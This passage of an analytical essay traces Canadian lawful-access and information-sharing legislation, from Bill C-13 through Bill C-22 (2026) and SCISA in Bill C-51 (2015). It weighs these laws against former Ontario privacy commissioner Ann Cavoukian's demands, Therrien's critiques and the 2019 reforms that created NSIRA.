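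Cavoukian was again one of many critics. OpenMedia's *Govt under huge pressure as its new Privacy Commissioner tells MPs* lists her alongside Carol Todd, whose daughter Amanda had been a victim of cyberbullying, and Stockwell Day, who as public safety minister in 2007 had promised not to propose warrantless access to internet customers' information. On June 2, Cavoukian, Clayton and Denham asked the committee to delay its study and offered to testify if the study went ahead. When the government refused to remove the surveillance provisions, a statement from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described the refusal as part of a pattern that Toews had begun with C-30.

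C-13 became law in December 2014 with those provisions intact. Parliament did not limit immunity to people who had acted reasonably, as Cavoukian had wanted in 2011. But *Spencer* made the immunity clause less useful. The clause covers only disclosures that no law prohibits, and the Court had rejected the idea that a police request alone gave a provider lawful authority to name an internet customer. In practice, the ruling did more to protect subscriber information than any change she obtained to the bill.

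### Bills C-2 and C-22

After *Spencer*, police who wanted a customer's name usually applied for a general production order, which required reasonable grounds to believe. In June 2025 a Liberal government proposed an easier method in Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act, which would have let police and CSIS demand certain facts about a customer without a warrant. They could have made these demands of anyone who provided services to the public, not only telecom companies. The Conservatives and New Democrats refused to support the bill, and the government lacked a majority. The government moved the lawful-access provisions into a separate bill, C-22, which it introduced on March 12, 2026.

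C-22 has two main tools for identifying customers. With a "confirmation of service demand", police can require a telecom provider to say whether it serves a particular person, account or identifier. They need a new production order from a judge to get the name, address and other details. So (2026) describes both tools as responses to *Spencer* and *Bykovets* in the Canadian Lawyer report *Federal government pitches new bill increasing law enforcement’s access to information*. The government's argument has changed little since 2012. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *How the new Criminal Code tools in Bill C-22 would work*, the tools would let police investigate threats earlier and act faster in urgent cases.

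The House of Commons passed the bill on June 18, after the government cut off debate, as Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reported. This time Conservatives were among those asking for stronger privacy protection. In November a Senate committee adopted 11 amendments. Only three of them passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon, according to Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of the bill (Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*):

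- the cabinet and the minister must be satisfied that each obligation they impose on providers is necessary and proportionate;
- a revised definition covers more of the security weaknesses that providers may refuse to create;
- the government must publish an annual report on the use of subscriber information orders.

*No Compromise* (Geist, 2026) recounts that police witnesses opposed the "necessary and proportionate" test and wanted C-22 passed without further change. The full Senate passed the bill on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Because of the amendments, it has gone back to the House of Commons and is not yet law.

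### How Bill C-22 measures up to her demands of 2011

No public comment by Cavoukian on C-2 or C-22 has been found, so the comparison here is between the text of C-22 and her 2011 letter. She might not weigh the differences the same way.

Cavoukian would get most of what she asked for on judicial approval. The Government of Canada (2026) stresses that police will still need a court's approval to obtain names, addresses or phone numbers. C-30 did not require this. In the fraud example, an officer without a warrant could make a provider confirm that it served the IP address, but would have to ask a judge for the customer's name. The law firm Fasken (2026) notes that the broader details available without a judge under C-2 now require a production order.

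Police may still seize subscriber information without an order if they have the grounds for one but an emergency makes it impracticable to apply. This exception fits Cavoukian's position fairly well, since she accepted immediate access in urgent cases. The rules for CSIS fit it less well. Police need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence before they demand a confirmation of service, but the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026) sets no such test for CSIS, which need only be carrying out specified duties. The bill also keeps the immunity for voluntary disclosure, again without requiring the person to have acted reasonably.

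C-22 sets a lower threshold than Cavoukian wanted, which was reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed an offence on the wiretap list. A judge could make the new order on reasonable grounds to suspect any federal offence, past or future. An officer with only a tip about a planned fraud might now get the customer's name, which her conditions would have prevented. The order also reaches further than C-30's list of six identifiers, since it can cover account numbers, the type and dates of service, and information that identifies the customer's devices.

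Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, asked senators to require grounds to believe and to limit the order to telecom providers. Justice officials had confirmed that even a daycare could receive one. There is a reasonable case for the lower threshold, because police often need a name at the start of an investigation, when they have little evidence, and *Spencer* did not decide which standard Parliament must use. But judicial review under that threshold gives weaker protection than Cavoukian had in mind.

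Cavoukian's letter said the government should never make providers store records about all their customers. Bill C-22 would allow this by letting the cabinet order major providers to keep categories of metadata, meaning data about communications without their content, for up to six months. The cabinet could include only categories it considers essential to investigations, and the bill excludes web browsing history and social media activities. Police would still need separate legal authority to obtain the stored records.

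Location data is the difficult part. Geist (2026) reports in *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* that officials want providers to keep signals between phones and cell towers that they do not always collect or keep now. These records could show where millions of people had been, almost none of them suspects. Cavoukian's example of the woman whose appointments reveal a pregnancy depends on such records. On December 2, the Senate voted 38 to 32 against an amendment that would have limited retention to metadata providers already collect. According to Geist (2026), in *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*, Dhillon was asked why retention was essential when C-2 had not included it, and he compared the data to what police used to get from the telephone book. That comparison is even weaker for records of people's movements.

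Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2*, argue that compulsory retention amounts to a warrantless seizure under the Charter, with the companies acting almost as agents of the state. They do not oppose lawful access as such, and *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* called a federal law long overdue. No court has ruled on their argument, and the government can answer that no official sees the data until police have legal grounds. But that does not address the risk of theft, because hackers can steal data only if companies have kept it. Cavoukian's "gold mine" warning fits C-22 much better than it did C-30.

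Cavoukian feared that officials would use regulations to demand back doors in encryption. C-22 has more protection against this than the bills she criticised. A provider need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to remove it. It can also refuse an obligation that would create a "systemic vulnerability", a weakness that could let unauthorised people access secure information. But the definition excludes risks that affect only people targeted under a warrant or similar authority. Geist thinks this leaves room for orders to build access into a service.

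The detailed requirements would again come through regulations, or through ministerial orders that providers may not freely disclose. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official whose review resembles a judge's, would have to approve each ministerial order. That is a real check, but Cavoukian wanted Parliament to vote on technical requirements. On the last day of debate, senators voted 49 to 13 against a clause that would have barred the government from using these powers to weaken end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. In *I Obviously Believe It Can*, Geist (2026) describes one supporter of the bill arguing both that the clause was unnecessary and that it would erode lawful access. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its security, which lends some support to Cavoukian's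 fear that such a law could discourage companies from offering strong encryption.

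## Bill C-51 of 2015 and the sharing of personal information

The lawful-access bills dealt with data that companies hold about their customers, whereas the first part of Bill C-51, the Security of Canada Information Sharing Act (SCISA), dealt with data that the federal government already held, such as tax returns, immigration files and border records. It let officials share this data with other parts of the government for security purposes, again without a judge's approval, but gave them no new way to collect information from the public.

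### How SCISA worked

SCISA allowed any federal institution to disclose information, on request or on its own initiative. Macleod put the number of these institutions at more than 100 in *Federal watchdogs warn security-bill snooping goes way too far*, an Ottawa Citizen report. Only 17 could receive the information, including CSIS, the RCMP, the border agency, the armed forces, the tax agency, the departments of health, finance and transport, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications.

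The information had to be relevant to the recipient's responsibilities for "activities that undermine the security of Canada". Those responsibilities included detecting and preventing such activities as well as investigating known ones. Relevance is an easy test to meet, because a record that might help the recipient can be relevant even if the recipient could do its job without it.

The definition of those activities was also broad. It included terrorism, espionage and sabotage, as well as interference with critical infrastructure, the administration of justice or the country's economic stability, if the activity undermined the security of Canada or its people. The bill originally exempted "lawful" advocacy, protest, dissent and artistic expression. Critics feared that the exemption would not cover a blockade or a march without a permit, and the House of Commons deleted the word "lawful".

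SCISA was subject to any federal law that prohibited or restricted a disclosure. The Privacy Act did little to limit sharing under SCISA, however, because it permits disclosures that another act authorises. An opinion article in The Tyee (2015) argued that the bill therefore "effectively neuters" the Privacy Act's main protections.

As first drafted, the bill also said that nothing in SCISA prevented a recipient from passing the information on "to any person, for any purpose", in accordance with the law. Researchers quoted by the University of Ontario Institute of Technology (UOIT, 2015) warned that "any person" could include foreign partners. The Commons replaced the clause, which removed the most alarming words but added no new limit. The new clause said that SCISA neither authorised nor prohibited further disclosure, which had to comply with other laws.

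### An example: travel records

Therrien, the federal Privacy Commissioner, gave Parliament a hypothetical example of how the parts work together, in which CSIS wants to find Canadians who are travelling abroad to join an armed group.

1. CSIS asks the border agency for records of everyone who has visited a country that fighters pass through on their way.
2. The border agency decides whether the records are relevant. Terrorism is within the definition and detection counts, so it can conclude that the whole list is relevant, tourists and business travellers included.
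3. CSIS compares the names with its own files and with information from other departments or foreign governments.
4. CSIS investigates the few people whose records fit a pattern. SCISA does not require it to delete the rest.

The fourth step exposed a conflict between SCISA and CSIS's own statute, which lets CSIS collect information about threats only where "strictly necessary". The border agency could therefore lawfully send CSIS a list that CSIS was not allowed to keep. Therrien asked whether CSIS was supposed to reject such information or whether SCISA had implicitly expanded CSIS's powers. For the other recipients, the necessity rule came from a Treasury Board directive, which is easier to change than a statute.

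### What Cavoukian said about the bill

Cavoukian had left office in mid-2014 to direct the Privacy and Big Data Institute at Ryerson University in Toronto. Her known public comments on Bill C-51 of 2015 amount to a few remarks to a Global News reporter on January 30, the day the government introduced it. "It wasn't as bad as I thought it was going to be," she said, according to Mehler Paperny (2015), in *Are you already violating feds' new anti-terror bill?*

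Cavoukian liked that the bill required judicial approval for powers such as longer detention without charge, but she doubted that the oversight was strong enough for the new powers. She also worried about freedom of speech, because forcing internet providers to take down websites could suppress dissent and a new offence of promoting terrorism might cover political satire. A judge had to order any takedown, which was the safeguard she usually asked for, but this would not have helped much if the definition the judge had to apply was too broad.

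The article does not quote her on information sharing, and no other statement by her on SCISA has been found, so "opposition" is a strong word for her recorded position on this bill. She was reacting within hours to a long and complicated text and may have become more critical later, as many people did, but others made the detailed case against SCISA.

Cavoukian gave an interview to IT World Canada three weeks earlier, before the bill existed, so her remarks were not a comment on it. She spoke on the day French police killed the gunmen behind that week's attacks in Paris. She expected governments to treat privacy as something to give up for safety, and said that "if we lose our freedoms, to me the terrorists have won".

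### The government's case

Two attacks in October 2014 led to the bill. On October 20, Martin Couture-Rouleau drove a car into two soldiers in Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, Quebec, killing one. Two days later, Michael Zehaf-Bibeau shot and killed a soldier at the National War Memorial in Ottawa and entered the Parliament buildings, where he was killed.

The Conservatives argued that some federal agencies lacked clear legal authority to share information about threats. This is a reasonable concern, because an official who is unsure whether the law allows a disclosure has good reason to refuse, and a passport officer or tax auditor may hold information that a security agency needs. Therrien himself accepted that more sharing could sometimes reveal a threat.

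It is harder to show that the gap needed a law as broad as SCISA. A witness before the Commons ethics committee, whose testimony openparliament.ca published, quoted a CSIS briefing note. According to the note, existing law "often" allowed sharing for national security, and better direction could bring significant improvements without new powers. The word "often" leaves room for a law to fill particular gaps, but the note does not support allowing nearly all federal records to be shared under a relevance test.

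The attacks were weak evidence that the sharing provisions were needed. Police had not identified Zehaf-Bibeau as a potential terrorist, and Mehler Paperny reported that Harper was not sure how the new measures could have stopped him. The RCMP already knew about Couture-Rouleau and had taken away his passport.

Harper rejected the idea that the bill threatened freedom. He said Canadians understood that their freedom and security "more often than not go hand in hand". Cavoukian made a very similar claim, that people could have both, so the claim is little help in judging the bill without details of the safeguards.

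### Therrien and the provincial commissioners

Therrien gave those details in *Bill C-51, the Anti-Terrorism Act, 2015*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada submitted to the Commons public safety committee on March 5, 2015. He warned that the 17 recipients could obtain potentially all the personal information that any department held on Canadians. Besides travel records, he mentioned tax files and information about young people, which agencies might search for signs of radicalisation.

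His main proposal was to replace relevance with necessity. If Parliament thought that too strict, he suggested requiring the recipient to assess whether the collection was reasonable and proportionate. The bill already applied a test of that kind to CSIS's new powers to disrupt threats. He also asked for:

- a narrower definition of activities that undermine security;
- a duty to discard information that a recipient had no right to collect, and to keep the rest only as long as necessary;
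- written agreements between the bodies sharing information, drafted in consultation with his office;
- a right for individuals to go to court over the misuse of their information;
- a parliamentary review after three years.

Oversight was the other large gap, since 14 of the 17 recipients had no independent body dedicated to reviewing them. Therrien's office could check how all 17 handled personal information, but not whether their security activities were lawful in general. The existing review bodies also could not share information about their investigations with one another. If CSIS passed a traveller's file to the RCMP, each agency's review body could examine only what its own agency had done.

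Therrien overstated the bill's effect when he said the agencies would gain "virtually limitless powers" to profile ordinary people. The Charter and each agency's own statute still applied. But he was right that SCISA itself set hardly any limits, and people would have had trouble enforcing the limits in other laws if they did not know that officials had shared their information.

Provincial and territorial privacy officials sent a joint letter to the same committee on March 6. The Manitoba Ombudsman (2015) announced that the officials shared Therrien's concerns, and Mel Holley, Manitoba's acting ombudsman, said the bill failed to strike the right balance between safety and privacy. Brian Beamish had succeeded Cavoukian in Ontario by then, so the letter is not evidence of her views.

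Radio Canada International's *Privacy watchdog blocked at hearings on terror law* (2015) reported that the Commons committee had declined to hear Therrien in person. He later testified before a Senate committee with three other federal watchdogs.

### Cavoukian's alternative: Privacy-Protective Surveillance

Cavoukian had already proposed a different way to search large amounts of data for terrorists. In September 2013, while still Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, she published a paper with Khaled El Emam, a University of Ottawa professor who specialises in protecting health data. Her office presented their system, Privacy-Protective Surveillance, as a "win-win" alternative to most counter-terrorism surveillance.

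The system would have combined three techniques. Software agents would search only for specified features, such as a suspicious combination of purchases. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform calculations on data without decrypting it, would keep the data encrypted throughout. A statistical model would then estimate how strongly the features together pointed to terrorism.

In the travel example, the software would compare encrypted travel records with other encrypted records and flag those that fitted the pattern. CSIS would not receive a list of names, and the tourists and business travellers would remain anonymous. Investigators would take the result to a judge, who would decide whether to release the key that revealed the person's identity. SC Magazine, which saw a draft, confirmed that police would need a warrant to decrypt flagged data.

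This design would protect those travellers much better than SCISA, because a judge would intervene before an official learned a name. But it would still search everyone's records, and the results could be poor even with accurate software. Suppose 100 people in a population of 35 million are planning attacks, and the system flags all of them along with one in 1,000 innocent people. It would flag about 35,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 350 would be a plotter. A judge should refuse to identify anyone on that evidence alone. The paper acknowledged part of this problem when it accepted that a single feature might not justify revealing an identity.

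The proposal is also in tension with Cavoukian's 2007 order against the Ottawa police database of second-hand sales, because she now accepted the analysis of data about people who were not suspects, provided that nobody could see whose data it was. Holding both positions is reasonable only if one trusts the encryption and whoever controls the key.

No evidence has been found that anyone built or tested the system. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out many of the details needed to develop it, and academics told SC Magazine that homomorphic encryption was then too slow for such large amounts of data. Unlike the casino face-recognition system, this was only a concept, so Parliament could not have adopted it in 2015 as a ready substitute for SCISA.

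### From passage to amendment

The Commons passed Bill C-51 of 2015 by 183 votes to 96 on May 6, the Senate passed it by 44 to 28 on June 9, and it became law on June 18. The Liberals, then in opposition, voted for it but promised to amend it if they won the election that autumn. They won, but changing the information-sharing provisions did not seem to be a high priority for them. VICE News' *There has been a sea change in privacy rights in Canada* noted that Justin Trudeau, the new prime minister, had praised those provisions in a speech that February, and that the party's platform did not mention reforming them.

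In his annual report of September 2016, Therrien said he was surprised that many agencies had not examined the new law's effect on people's personal information, according to a Canadian Press story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2016). Government policy required a formal privacy assessment for any new programme that used personal information. The finding undermines the argument that internal rules would make up for a permissive statute, although it does not show that agencies misused their powers. Therrien again asked the government to replace relevance with necessity.

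The National Security Act, 2017, which Parliament passed in June 2019, addressed some of the criticism. It renamed SCISA the Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act. An institution may now disclose information only if it is satisfied that the disclosure will contribute to the recipient's security responsibilities and will not affect anyone's privacy more than is reasonably necessary in the circumstances. It must also tell the recipient how accurate and reliable the information is, a sensible precaution after the case of Maher Arar.

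Recipients must destroy or return unneeded personal information as soon as feasible. This duty does not cover information related to CSIS's main intelligence work, where the agency's own "strictly necessary" rule applies. The act also narrowed the definition of activities that undermine security, although the definition still covers more than terrorism. Protest and dissent are now exempt unless carried out in conjunction with an activity that undermines security.

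In the travel example, the border agency could no longer send the whole list merely because it was relevant. It would have to consider the privacy of the tourists listed, and would probably have to narrow the request by date, route or some other sign of risk. But the agency would still make that decision itself. Therrien had not asked for a judge to approve each disclosure, and the act did not require this.

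### The new review agency and SARA

The 2019 reform also created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which replaced the Security Intelligence Review Committee, which had reviewed only CSIS, and the commissioner who had reviewed CSE. NSIRA can examine the national security and intelligence work of any federal department, so it filled the gap in review that Therrien had identified for 14 of the 17 recipients. It can follow a file from one agency to another and coordinate its work with the Privacy Commissioner's. Institutions must send NSIRA their records of disclosures every year, and it publishes an annual report on the disclosures.

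NSIRA resembles SARA, the watchdog Cavoukian had proposed, in being independent and reporting every year. In one respect it goes further, since it covers every kind of national security activity. In others it falls well short of her plan:

- **Ordinary policing.** SARA would have supervised access to communications data in general. NSIRA has no role when the RCMP seeks a customer's name in a routine fraud case, and none over provincial or municipal police.
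- **Notice.** NSIRA's law has nothing like the duty to notify people that Cavoukian wanted alongside SARA, so a tourist whose travel records went to CSIS would probably never find out.

The second difference matters more. NSIRA hears complaints about CSIS, CSE and the RCMP's national security work, but people rarely complain about a disclosure they don't know about, as Cavoukian pointed out in 2011. NSIRA can partly compensate by choosing its own cases to review. It can make findings and recommendations, but it cannot order an agency to follow them.

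The public inquiry into the Arar case is a more likely source for NSIRA than SARA is, and there is no sign that ministers took the idea from Cavoukian. The inquiry recommended much broader review of national security agencies in 2006, and Therrien cited it when he criticised the bill in 2015.
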